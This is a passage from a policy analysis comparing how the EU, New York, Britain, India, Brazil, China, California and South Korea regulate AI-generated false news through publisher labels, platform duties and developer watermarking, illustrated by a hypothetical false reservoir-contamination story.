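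The New York bill exempts content eligible for copyright registration. US copyright law protects only human authorship, so purely machine-written text does not qualify, but a work containing AI material can qualify if a person contributed enough. New York would therefore exempt a publisher because a human helped write the article, whereas the EU does so because a human checked it, so the same article could be exempt under one and not the other.

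| What a person did with the AI draft | Label under the EU rule | Label under New York's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Corrected the spelling and approved it | Yes | Probably |
| Checked every fact and changed nothing | No, if someone holds editorial responsibility | Probably |
| Rewrote much of it without checking the facts | Yes | Probably not |

The EU's approach better addresses the concern about false news, because a reporter who rewrites a chatbot's invented story in livelier prose may get a copyright without making the story true.

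#### The unions' case and the case against

The NewsGuild, which represents journalists, backs the bill along with unions of writers, actors and directors. The guild's president, Jon Schleuss, told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that language models work by probability and do not understand the difference between fact and fiction. Many newsrooms have AI guidelines, but he objects that newsrooms "can change them at will" and that nobody can enforce them.

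Fahy argues that undisclosed AI text damages trust in the press. For example, soon after she introduced her bill, a website with no named directors and no sources reported that it had already passed. She told the Senate that the story was clearly AI-generated, according to The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature*.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the bill unworkable and constitutionally suspect. The bill does not define "substantially", so editors would have to guess whether machine transcription, translation or summarising meets that threshold, though Fahy said in debate that spell-checking would not. Eligibility for the copyright exemption is also uncertain because it depends on the facts of each work, and a newsroom would have to consider it for every article, image and broadcast segment. R Street expects outlets to label everything or give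 up AI, and expects small ones to suffer most because they cannot afford compliance staff.

R Street's constitutional argument relies on a 1974 Supreme Court decision that struck down a Florida law requiring newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticised. A label is much shorter than a reply, but both requirements make a newspaper print something it would rather leave out. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press adds that the law on advertisements is a poor precedent, since commercial speech has less protection than editorial speech. He also worries that a politically motivated official could use the injunction power against a critical outlet.

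The bill's supporters have also made it harder to defend. R Street points out that its text declares a strong government interest in preserving "human news work". Informing readers is probably a better justification in court than protecting journalists' jobs, and combining the two gives judges reason to doubt which purpose the label serves.

The objection about vagueness is strong, but legislators could meet much of it by replacing the copyright test with a review test like the EU's. R Street's prediction that small outlets will abandon AI is less certain. Printing a label costs almost nothing, so whether they do depends on how much legal advice they need and whether labels drive readers away. But if outlets label everything to be safe, readers will not be able to tell unchecked stories from checked ones.

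### How often newspapers use AI without disclosing it

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) examined 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, flagged 9.1% of them. About 5.2% appeared to be AI-generated and 3.9% a mixture of human and AI writing. The flagged share was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones.

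The researchers then examined 200 flagged articles by hand, each from a different newspaper. Only seven disclosed the use of AI. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed it under published rules and two banned it. The often-quoted finding that 94% of publishers did not disclose AI use is based on this count of policies, not on disclosures in the articles.

They also looked for invented claims in 100 articles that the program had classed as AI-generated and 100 that it had classed as human-written. Of these, 41 of the AI articles and five of the human ones contained at least one invented claim. Typical errors were fabricated quotes, wrong statistics and wrong dates.

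Some of the researchers work for Pangram's maker, which has an interest in showing that its product works. But false alarms cannot explain the result. An outside test cited in the study found that Pangram wrongly flags 0.08% of human texts. At that rate, about 150 of the 17,059 articles it flagged would be false alarms. A rival detector agreed with Pangram on 88% of a test set of 1,000 articles. The disagreements were mostly over texts that Pangram had classed as AI-generated, so the exact share is less certain than the general finding.

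The audit supports Schleuss's complaint that voluntary disclosure is not working, at least in the United States. It also supports R Street's point that a labelling law would mainly burden small papers, since they use AI text most. But it does not show how many articles would need a label under either law. Pangram cannot detect whether an editor checked an article. For the 43% of flagged articles that are mixed, it also cannot detect whether AI drafted the story or polished a few paragraphs.

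A regulator using the same software would face the same limits. It could quickly pick out suspicious articles but would then have to ask the outlet who had reviewed them. The *Argonaut*, one outlet in the sample, would have been an easy case because Russell and colleagues found that it was an entirely AI-generated newspaper with invented reporters.

### The reservoir story under the publisher rules

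Suppose, as in the original example, that nobody reads the item before publication, and that the site's operator aims it at readers in the EU. He must label the story as AI-generated because contaminated drinking water is a matter of public health and he runs the site for money. This duty applies whether the story is true or false, so he breaches the AI Act if he omits the label and complies fully if he includes it, even though the false story still reaches three million people. He should also take proportionate steps to ensure the label appears where the platform's users first see the item. The Commission strongly encourages the platform to preserve the label, but Article 50 does not require it to.

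New York's bill would also require a label, and its penalties could be much heavier than the EU's for a business this small. If a court treated each unlabelled item as a separate offence, 200 items published in one day could bring $996,000 in penalties. The EU rule caps the same operator's fine at 3% of his yearly turnover.

If the operator hires an editor who looks at the reservoir item for 20 seconds, fixes a typo and approves it, the EU label is still compulsory under the Commission's reading, which does not count this as review. Any fine falls on the operator, not the editor. New York would probably require a label too, because fixing a typo adds almost no authorship.

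The operator can now claim that a human approved every story, which makes a breach harder to prove. But the site's output undermines that claim. An editor who works eight hours without a break has 2.4 minutes for each of 200 items, which is not enough to confirm most of them with anyone. If the site published ten items a day and the editor phoned the water company, the exemption would apply, and the site would probably not publish the story.

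Neither law would compensate the bottling firm for any of its $100,000 loss. The firm would have to sue, and the hurried editor's conduct might help its case. Reading that the town's water was contaminated and not making one phone call to check looks more careless than a failure of unsupervised software. The firm could still lose, because English and American courts rarely award damages for purely financial loss caused by carelessness.

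## Duties on the platforms that distribute it

Three million people saw the reservoir story because a platform showed it to them. It might have reached only a few hundred on the operator's own website. The case for regulating platforms is that a false report usually does more harm the more people see it, and platforms largely control how many do. They can slow a post's spread within seconds, wherever its author lives. They also earn advertising money from the views and, unlike the operator, can pay a large fine.

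Platform duties can also spare the state from judging whether particular stories are true. A regulator can check whether a company assessed the risk of false health alarms, tested its ranking system and answered complaints, without ruling on whether any particular alarm was true. This may help such laws survive in court. By the end of 2025, no court had struck down any of the platform laws that Abbas and colleagues coded, whereas Indian judges had struck down a government fact-checking unit.

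Countries differ in how much they require of platforms. Section 230 shields American platforms from most liability for users' posts, and South Korea requires eight large platforms to run complaints systems. The EU, Britain, India and Brazil impose stricter duties, which vary from one to another.

### The EU: illegal content and systemic risk

Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, any service that hosts users' content is exempt from liability for illegal material a user posted if it did not know about the material or removed it promptly after finding out. Article 16 requires hosts to let anyone report content. A report counts as knowledge if a careful company could see from it, without detailed legal analysis, that the content is illegal. Article 8 bars authorities from requiring hosts to monitor everything their users post.

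A false news story is usually lawful, so these rules rarely require a platform to remove one. Under the recitals of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), illegal content is broadly what EU or national law already forbids offline, such as terrorist material or counterfeit goods. They treat disinformation separately, as a risk to society. If a reader reports the reservoir story as false, the platform therefore has no duty to delete it unless the story also breaks a national law. It might be defamatory, for example, or it might fall under the criminal offences that a few member states, including Greece and Hungary, have for some false news that alarms the public.

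Lawful falsehoods matter more under the risk duties in Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act. Very large platforms and search engines must assess the risks their services pose to civic discourse, elections and public health at least once a year. They must then take reasonable and proportionate steps to reduce those risks, such as changing how their systems rank posts. Independent auditors check their compliance, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

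One possible step listed in Article 35, which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces, is to put prominent markings on any "generated or manipulated image, audio or video" that falsely appears authentic and give users a tool to flag such material. This step does not cover written text, so a platform could adopt it in full and leave a chatbot's article unmarked. The list only gives examples, however, so the Commission could still ask for measures on AI text.

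On the better reading of the EU's Digital Services Act, the Commission cannot add to the kinds of speech that parliaments have made illegal. It can press a platform to suppress illegal content, but against lawful falsehoods it can demand only measures that apply whatever a post claims, such as limits on how fast any post can spread. Critics worry that Article 35 is vague enough to let the Commission decide what is true, and the EU's courts have not yet tested the narrower reading. A company that wants to stay on good terms with its regulator may also do more than the law requires.

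#### The fine against X

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over its paid "blue checkmark", its advertising archive and its treatment of researchers. The checkmark left users more exposed to scams such as impersonation fraud, according to Pingen (2026) in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. X also kept researchers from gathering its public data independently, and the official procedure for requesting data had many obstacles, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The limits on researchers matter most for AI-generated news, because outsiders need the platform's data to measure how far a false story travelled.

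The Commission took almost two years to reach that decision. When it announced the fine, it was still investigating X's handling of illegal content and information manipulation, which is more relevant to false news.

In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to repair the archive and give researchers free access to public data. A month earlier, a board of national regulators had advised that the plan was insufficient, largely because its audit measures were weak, as the Commission acknowledged in *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit.

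X and its owner, Elon Musk, have each asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. In September 2026 the US government applied to join the case on their side. In *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), the US Department of Justice objects that the Commission is acting beyond its territory and disregarding the corporate structure to pursue a shareholder. The Commission tied the fine to the turnover of X Holdings or of the "single economic unit" that Musk ultimately controls. If the court accepts the wider unit, the 6% ceiling could rise with the revenue of companies unrelated to social media. A Commission spokesman replied that it had "a solid case", according to Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

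#### Scam advertisements and the design of feeds

The enforcement action closest to AI-made falsehoods is more recent. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission published *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), which concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Millions of these ads drew billions of views in the EU, and some used AI-generated or altered content to impersonate public figures who had supposedly grown rich from an investment. The Commission preliminarily found that Meta did not properly study this tactic and left the risk largely unchanged through four annual assessments. It suggests verifying advertisers, training reviewers and exchanging warnings with banks.

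Meta can still contest these findings. Fraud is also illegal throughout the EU, so the Commission can demand measures aimed at fraudulent content. On the narrower reading of Article 35, it could not do the same for a false but lawful report about a reservoir. At most, it could object to the design of a feed, as in Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). A feed that spreads alarming stories from new and unknown sites more slowly would hold back the reservoir story, but also true warnings from such sites.

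### Britain: duties that mostly stop at crimes

The platform duties in Britain's Online Safety Act also start with illegal content. Platforms must assess the risk of it, run proportionate systems to deal with it, and take it down swiftly once they know about it. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

The strictest duties cover a list of priority offences, including foreign interference, so platforms must take steps to keep users from seeing a false-news campaign that a foreign state runs illegally. The list does not include the section 179 offence of sending a message one knows to be false. A platform has to remove such a message only after learning of it, and only if there are reasonable grounds to infer every element of the offence, including the poster's knowledge and intention to cause harm. If a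 bot produced the content, the state of mind that counts under the Act is that of the person who can be assumed to control the bot. But a moderator who receives a complaint about the reservoir story sees an article and an account name, which are weak evidence of what anybody knew.

The bill once contained duties on lawful content that is harmful to adults, which might have covered false health news. Ministers removed these duties in late 2022 after objections about free speech. For lawful falsehoods, the main remaining duty requires the largest platforms to apply their own terms of service consistently, which helps only if those terms forbid the falsehood.

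*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined the published rules of 40 popular social media platforms in spring 2025. Just over two-thirds explicitly addressed AI-generated content, mostly by extending existing content rules to it or asking for disclosure. Platforms can also loosen their rules, as Meta did in 2025 when it replaced its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States with notes written by users. In the same year, a House of Commons committee concluded that the Online Safety Act would have made little difference to the false claims behind the 2024 riots even if it had been fully in force.

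Ofcom's dealings with X show that its attention is on hate and terror content and sexualised images. According to Ofcom's *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026), X has submitted its first quarterly report on how it handles user reports of suspected hate and terror content. Ofcom is also still investigating Grok, the chatbot built into X, in a case that began with sexualised images of real people.

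#### Chatbots

The Act was written before chatbots became popular, and it covers them unevenly. A chatbot that searches several websites can count as a search service, and one that lets users share its output with each other can count as a social service. A chatbot that only talks with one person at a time and doesn't search the web can fall outside the Act. In February 2026 the government promised to bring all chatbots under the duties on illegal content. On 8 December it opened a seven-week consultation on how to do so, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026).

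Closing this gap would do little about false news, because the proposed duties concern illegal content. When a chatbot wrongly tells a resident that her water is unsafe, the company that runs it has usually committed no crime.

### India: removal within three hours

In February 2026 India amended its rules for online intermediaries. Platforms must now remove unlawful content within three hours of a court order or a written notice from an authorised government official, down from 36 hours. For complaints about intimate images, including AI-made ones, the limit is two hours. A platform that misses a deadline risks losing its hosting immunity and can then face the same lawsuits and prosecutions as the person who posted the content.

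The amendment also regulates "synthetically generated information", meaning realistic computer-created or computer-altered audio or visual material that people are likely to take for a real person or event. Large platforms must ask uploaders whether their material is synthetic, use technical tools to check the answer, and prominently label synthetic material. Ordinary editing in good faith is exempt. Text falls outside the definition, as it does in the EU's list, so the chatbot's article would not need a label, though a fake video of dead fish in the reservoir would. The three-hour deadline applies to unlawful content of any kind, including text.

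A short deadline is easy to justify in an emergency, because a fake video of a riot can start a real one the same afternoon, and a duty to remove it within 36 hours would then do little good. But three hours is rarely enough for a company to check the facts, find a lawyer who reads the relevant language and challenge an order it thinks is wrong. The safest course is to obey nearly every order. The rules encourage this by confirming that a platform does not lose its immunity by removing synthetic content.

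India's system also loses the main advantage of regulating platforms, because an official can order the removal of a particular item without first going to a judge. The official must say that the content is unlawful, not just false, but public-order laws are broad enough to cover many false reports. X challenged the online portal that officials use to send many of these removal notices. The Karnataka High Court rejected its petition in September 2025, and X appealed.

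### Brazil: notices, judges and an election

For a decade, Brazilian law generally made platforms liable for users' posts only if they disobeyed a court order. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held that this rule, Article 19 of the 2014 internet law, was partly unconstitutional because it did not protect people enough. Until Congress passes a new law, a platform that ignores a private notice about criminal or otherwise unlawful content can be liable for the damage.

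The court kept the old rule for defamation, so that a politician cannot get criticism deleted merely by complaining about it. But for paid promotion and artificial distribution networks such as bots, it presumes that the platform is liable even without a notice, unless the platform shows that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time. For certain grave offences, such as terrorism and sexual crimes against children, platforms must prevent mass circulation, and they are liable for systemic failures rather than for individual posts they miss.

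Brazil's Supreme Court left election rules to the Superior Electoral Court, which both writes regulations and judges disputes. Since 2024 its rules have banned deepfakes in campaigns and required labels on other AI-made campaign material. Platforms share liability if they do not promptly remove certain content during the campaign, including plainly false claims that threaten the integrity of the vote. For the 2026 elections the court also barred AI systems from recommending candidates and banned new AI-made material depicting candidates during the last three days before voting.

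Brazil had spent two years preparing for fake candidates, but its main dispute with a platform in the October 2026 runoff was over the reach of real ones. According to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026), the court ordered Meta not to limit the reach of candidates' content without justification, and ruled that recommending candidates by algorithm was illegal. Meta attributed the incidents to technical failures and denied political bias. The episode shows that a court can intervene quickly over reach as well as content, though not whether the AI rules reduced false stories. The EU has taken years over similar questions.

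### Why Australia gave up its bill

Australia failed to pass a law regulating platforms' systems rather than particular posts. The government's misinformation bill of September 2024 would have made platforms assess and publish their misinformation risks. The media regulator could have approved industry codes or imposed its own standards, backed by fines of up to 5% of worldwide turnover, but could not have ordered a platform to delete a particular post. The bill covered content that was reasonably verifiable as false and likely to contribute to serious harm, and exempted satire and professional news.

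The government withdrew the bill in November 2024 because it could not pass the Senate. The conservative opposition called it censorship. The Greens thought it did too little about the deliberate mass distribution of falsehoods and objected to its exemption for large media owners. Abbas and colleagues attribute the failure to sustained political opposition and concern about free expression.

The free-speech critics identified a real weakness in the argument for systems duties. The Australian regulator would not have judged single posts, but it would have needed some view of which posts were misinformation to decide whether a platform was controlling it. The EU avoids part of this problem because most of its enforcement so far has concerned advertising archives, reporting buttons and fraud. The more directly a regulator uses such duties against lawful false news, the more it faces the same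 problem.

### Do fines make platforms remove too much?

A platform loses very little when it deletes one lawful post, but a regulator that finds it left too much illegal content online can fine it a percentage of its worldwide turnover. Critics conclude that a cautious company will delete anything doubtful, starting with satire, minority opinions and accurate but alarming news.

Defenders of the EU's approach reply that it also punishes careless removal. Platforms must tell users why they removed or demoted a post and give them six months to complain. Users can also take the dispute to an independent body, but its decision does not bind the platform. The Commission has enforced these rights. When it announced preliminary findings against Meta in October 2025, an EU official said the case also concerned "moderation that has gone too far", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource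 Centre's *Meta and TikTok found in breach of Digital Services Act*.

Meta has since made legally binding commitments, which the European Commission announced on 30 November 2026 in *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta has four months to carry them out. Users will reach the reporting tool in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). People who appeal against a removal will be able to explain their case in a text box and attach three files. Facebook users did not have this text box before, which suggests that a formal right of appeal may be worth little until a regulator looks at the form.

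The evidence on over-removal of lawful posts is mixed. An early example, a 2017 German law, gave large platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal posts and allowed fines of up to €50 million. In the first half of 2018, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter each removed content in fewer than a third of the cases that users reported under the law. The threat of fines therefore did not make them delete everything users reported, but the figures do not show how many of the removed posts were lawful.

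The Future of Free Speech, a research group that campaigns for free expression, examined comments that had disappeared from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden. It reported in 2024 that at least 87% of those in each sample were lawful. The study does not isolate the effect of the law, because platforms and page owners also delete spam, insults and off-topic comments for their own reasons, and would do so without the threat of fines. The Commission's figures suggest that independent appeal bodies overturned the platforms' decisions in about half of the disputes they closed in early 2025. Only determined users get that far, so the share of wrong decisions overall is probably lower.

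Platforms clearly remove a great deal of lawful content, but it is unclear how much of this is due to the threat of fines. The risk of wrongful removal looks greatest where deadlines are short and platforms face no penalty for it, which describes India better than the EU. Indian users can appeal a removal to a government-appointed committee, but by then a news item has usually lost its audience.

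### The reservoir story on the platform

Nobody in the story lied, and the item is text. This takes it outside many of the rules above.

| Law | Must the platform remove the item? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| EU | No, if it breaks no national law | A clear notice that the item is unlawful, for example because it defames the water company |
| Britain | No | Evidence that the operator knew it was false and meant to harm readers |
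| India | Only after an order, then within three hours | An official who decides that the alarm threatens public order |
| Brazil | Probably, after a notice | Paid promotion, which would make the platform presumptively liable without one |

In Brazil, liability rests on an old minor offence of causing alarm by announcing a danger that does not exist. If the bottling firm sent the platform a clean laboratory report and the platform ignored it, the firm could sue for the loss that followed. It would probably not recover any of the $100,000 it lost before the notice. The firm's position is weaker in the EU, where the Digital Services Act lets users of a service claim compensation for breaches of the Act, but the firm would have to prove that a breach, such as a badly designed feed, caused its loss.

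Suppose the three million views arrive evenly over 24 hours, or 125,000 an hour. If an Indian official orders removal ten hours after publication, 1.25 million people have already seen the story. The platform has three hours to comply, by which time about 1.6 million will have seen it. Removal at the deadline would therefore spare about 1.4 million people the false alarm, and immediate removal would spare 1.75 million. Under the old 36-hour limit, the platform could have complied after everyone had seen the story. A good ranking system could spare more people by slowing the story's spread in the first hour, before any official had heard of it. The EU's risk duties are meant to encourage this, but they work through yearly assessments and would never require the platform to slow this particular story.

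Hosting immunity covers only what users supply, so the platform's AI assistant is in a different position from its feed. In the EU, Articles 34 and 35 probably cover an assistant built into a very large platform, because they extend to the service's algorithmic systems. The platform would then have to consider how often the assistant repeats false local news as fact, and what it could reasonably do about it. The bottling firm would still not receive any money as a result.

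## Duties on AI developers to mark what their models produce

A marking duty requires an AI developer to attach a visible label or a hidden, machine-readable signal to what its system produces. The developer of the chatbot that wrote the reservoir story is involved before any publisher or platform, so this one duty can affect whatever anyone later does with the text.

A marking duty gives regulators fewer parties to supervise, because far fewer companies build chatbots than post online. An operator abroad receives text that already contains the mark, and the EU's rule also binds developers outside the EU if people inside it use the output. Like a publisher's duty to label, a marking duty needs no ruling on truth, because officials check only that the mark is there and that a detector can find it. Users can still write and post what they like. The European Commission points out that large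 platforms can also use the marks to find AI-generated material when they assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate.

A company that marks its output may lose customers to rivals that don't. OpenAI scrapped a plan to watermark ChatGPT's text in 2024, after a company survey found that almost 30% of users would use the product less if it had watermarks, according to Search Engine Journal. A legal duty on all developers would also remove this disadvantage among companies that obey it.

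### Four laws compared

The EU, China, California and South Korea all have marking duties in force.

| | EU | China | California | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act, Article 50(2) | Labelling measures of 2025 | AI Transparency Act | AI Basic Act |
| Covers text? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Other media | Images, audio, video | Images, audio, video, virtual scenes | Images, audio, video | Images, audio, video |
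| Type of mark | Hidden | Visible and hidden | Hidden, plus a visible one if the user wants it | Visible, or hidden with a notice; clear notice for realistic fakes |
| Who must act | Developers | Developers, platforms and users | Developers of systems with over one million monthly users | Companies that offer AI products or services |
| Main exemptions | Routine editing, translation, source code | No visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility | Services offering only their own games, films or television | Less intrusive notice for art |
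| Start date | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for existing systems | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026 | 22 January 2026 |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Depends on other laws | $5,000 per violation, counted daily | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

### The EU's hidden mark

Article 50(2) of the AI Act applies to whoever offers an AI system under their own name. A company that builds a news-writing tool on another firm's model must therefore make sure the tool's output carries a mark. It can rely on the model maker's mark, but it remains responsible if that mark is inadequate.

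The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. In March 2026, Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues objected in *Transparency as Architecture* that the Act defines none of these terms in a way developers could test. They also doubted that any marking system could handle text that people and software had taken turns writing.

The Commission's guidelines partly address this objection. They define robustness, for example, as a detector's ability to keep working after common alterations and deliberate attacks, and they cover text that mixes human and AI writing. But they set no maximum error rate, and until common benchmarks exist, developers may rely on their own internal tests, which national authorities can review. The objection still has force, because two companies could meet the same standard with detectors of very different quality. Garina (2026),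 in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, also expects much to depend on how national authorities interpret the rules.

The developers' section of the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains how to mark each type of content. Images, audio and video need both signed metadata, stored in the file, and an invisible watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. A developer may also keep a log of its output and compare suspicious text with it, but a log alone does not satisfy the code.

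Readers cannot see the marks without a detection tool. Developers must provide such tools for free, but for plain text they may restrict access to verified experts, such as regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, because the results can mislead. The code treats this restriction as temporary until detectors improve. Until then, someone who reads a suspicious article may be unable to use the tool designed to show its origin.

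The exemptions depend on what the AI contributes to the text. Developers need not mark text that their models only translate or correct for grammar, but they must mark summaries and substantial rewrites. If a person makes up a false story and has a chatbot translate it into 20 languages, none of the translations needs a mark.

The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, dates from 24 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, and came into force three days later. It kept the August start date of the marking duty for new systems but gave those already on the market until 2 December. That grace period has now ended (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Nobody has to mark older output retroactively. A developer with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion now risks a fine of up to €300 million.

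By 18 November the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories, 103 of which had signed the section for developers. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list does not include the company behind the chatbot Grok, or the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Article 50(2) still binds them if they offer their systems in the EU.

### China, California and South Korea

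Under China's labelling measures, developers must put a visible label on content that could confuse the public and write hidden information into the file's metadata, including the name or code of the service and a reference number for the item. Users must also declare any AI-made content they post, and nobody may maliciously remove, alter or hide a label.

Chinese platforms must then check posts for signs of AI generation. If a platform finds AI metadata in a file, it labels the post as AI-generated. If it finds no metadata but the user has declared the content AI-generated, the label says the post may be AI-generated. If it detects only traces of AI generation, the label says the post is suspected of being AI-generated. The EU merely encourages platforms to preserve marks. China's system is therefore more likely to warn readers, but it requires platforms to inspect what everybody posts.

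The Chinese system also makes speakers easier to trace, because the authorities could use a service's code and a reference number to ask the service who created an item. The Commission's guidelines instead advise developers not to process information about the creator for marking purposes. This protects dissidents and whistleblowers but makes the mark less useful for finding the source of a hoax.

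A developer in China can supply content without the visible label at a user's request, provided it has explained the user's labelling duties and keeps records for at least six months. The measures contain no fines, and authorities punish breaches under other laws. In April 2026 they took action over labelling against three ByteDance tools for making content: the video editor Jianying, the companion-chatbot app Maoxiang and the image and video generator Jimeng AI.

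California's AI Transparency Act applies to systems with more than one million monthly users. A developer must embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, let users add a visible one, and provide a free public detection tool. The hidden disclosure identifies the developer, the system and the time of creation. A 2025 amendment moved the start date from January to August 2026 and will require large platforms to show users this information from 2027. Each day of violation counts separately, so one continuing breach could cost about $1.8 million a year.

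The Act does not cover text. This makes compliance easier, because pasted text cannot carry metadata as files can, but it also leaves out the cheapest kind of false news to produce. An AI-written article falsely reporting that a reservoir is contaminated falls outside the Act, however many people read it.

South Korea's AI Basic Act covers text but puts the duty on companies that offer AI products or services. They must tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI and indicate that the output is AI-made. Realistic fake sound, images and video need a notice that people can clearly recognise. Someone who only uses an AI tool to make an article or a film has no duty under the Act, so the notice on AI-generated text usually reaches the person who requested the text, not its readers. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and the maximum fine is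 small for a large developer.

### How developers responded

Anthropic went further than OpenAI in marking text. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026), it uses a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that slightly influences which words the model chooses. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that all Claude models launched since 2 August have the watermark and that users cannot turn it off. Anthropic promised in *How Claude marks AI-generated content* to add it to older models too. The company applies the mark worldwide, not just in Europe.

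Google uses SynthID to mark text, photos, audio and video, according to the United Nations University. OpenAI signed the same code, but Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that OpenAI's watermarking in August focused mainly on images and sound. ChatGPT was on the market long before August, so the EU deadline for marking its text was 2 December.

Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, said that watermarking reduces quality only in very short texts, which is why the code has a threshold of 200 tokens, as Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (2026). She was replying to critics who argued that a watermark must make writing worse because it interferes with the choice of words. She was defending her own work, but Anthropic also reports no practical loss of quality, and it would have commercial reasons to resist a rule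 that made its product worse.

#### The burden on honest users

A more serious complaint is that marks mainly affect people with nothing to hide. A propagandist can rewrite the text heavily or run a downloaded model without the watermark, while a reporter with an ordinary subscription cannot avoid the watermark. According to Axios, Claude's mark may appear in human-written text that the chatbot only proofread, formatted or translated. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka also finds the rule very strict and has asked why it should affect users outside Europe. One reply was that a developer cannot know where a text will end up.

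The developer's method causes much of the extra marking. The EU exempts proofreading and translation, but Anthropic's system can mark that text anyway. A reporter who wrote an article and asked Claude to fix the commas could then face questions from an editor, or from a regulator with access to the detector.

Sorting exempt edits from the rest would be difficult, though. For *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on contested topics while preserving the original voice and meaning. They used a set of classifiers to score each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The models still shifted the opinions expressed, for instance towards gun control and against atheism, and one model did so on every topic tested. Under the Commission's guidelines, an edit that changes a text's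 meaning, style or intent needs a mark, even if a user might call it polishing.

The study measures opinions rather than factual claims and relies on software to judge them. Even so, it gives developers a reason to mark edited text too, since they can't reliably tell when an edit has changed the meaning.

Marking otherwise places little burden on honest users, because the mark is invisible and Anthropic says nobody can trace it to a person, an organisation or a chat. It becomes a real burden if editors, employers or platforms treat it as proof that no human did the work. If platforms started to show marked text to fewer people, careless publishers would also have a reason to remove the marks, which they lack now. Many of these publishers, like the operator in the reservoir story, want to save money rather than evade detection, so a marking rule may still catch them even though determined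 propagandists can avoid it.

### New York's vetoed accuracy warning

Bill A3411-A, which Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed in November, would have required AI services to show users an accuracy warning rather than mark their output. The warning would have appeared only inside the service, so it would not have stayed with text that someone copied and published elsewhere.

According to Campbell, Hochul objected that the bill was too broad and might conflict with free-speech protections. It would have required the same warning on a program for writing poems as on one that answers medical questions.

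The constitutional objection is plausible but not decisive. In 1985 the US Supreme Court allowed states to make advertisers disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services. A notice that chatbots make errors would be factual, and most large chatbots already show one. But a court might not extend that rule from advertising to software that writes essays and fiction. California's approach carries less risk because it mostly requires hidden metadata and lets the user decide whether to add a visible label.

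The warning would probably have changed little for readers of false news. A user sees the same notice above a correct answer and an invented one, and people who later read a published article don't see it. It could matter more in court, where an operator who had seen a warning every day that his chatbot made mistakes would find it harder to argue that he had no reason to check.

### The reservoir story under the marking rules

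Suppose the reservoir item is 400 words long and the chatbot's developer follows the EU rule, so the text contains a watermark. If the day's other 199 items are all accurate and also long enough for the detector, it flags 200 articles, of which one is false. The watermark correctly shows that a machine wrote them, but it gives no reason to suspect the reservoir item more than any of the others. If the water company used the same chatbot to write a correction, the watermark would not distinguish it from the false story.

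Neither a false item of 100 words nor a one-sentence answer from the platform's AI assistant would need a watermark. If the operator downloaded a model and built his own news-writing system, he would probably become a provider, which would require him to mark its output.

The three million people who see the item would be most likely to get a warning in China, where the operator must declare that the text is AI-made and the platform must then label it. If he doesn't declare it, the platform must rely on detecting traces of AI generation, because text pasted into a website loses its metadata. In South Korea, the operator would see a notice from the chatbot that the text is AI-made, but the Act would not require him to tell his readers. California would require a mark only if he added an AI-made picture of dead fish from one of the large services.

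The developer does not become liable for the false claim in any of these places. The marking rule applies whether or not the content is accurate, so a company complies by marking the reservoir story correctly and breaks the rule by failing to mark an accurate weather report. Marking does not protect the operator either. Under the Commission's guidelines, authorities must judge whether content is illegal without regard to its mark, so a correctly marked article can still be defamatory.

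The mark could still serve as evidence for the bottling firm. If the operator claimed that a reporter had written the item, a positive result from the developer's detector would count against him, though the firm might need a journalist or researcher to run the check. The result would not prove that nobody had read the item. To recover any of the $100,000 from the chatbot's developer, the firm would have to show that the developer is legally responsible for the false statement itself.

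## Whether AI companies answer for false statements their models make

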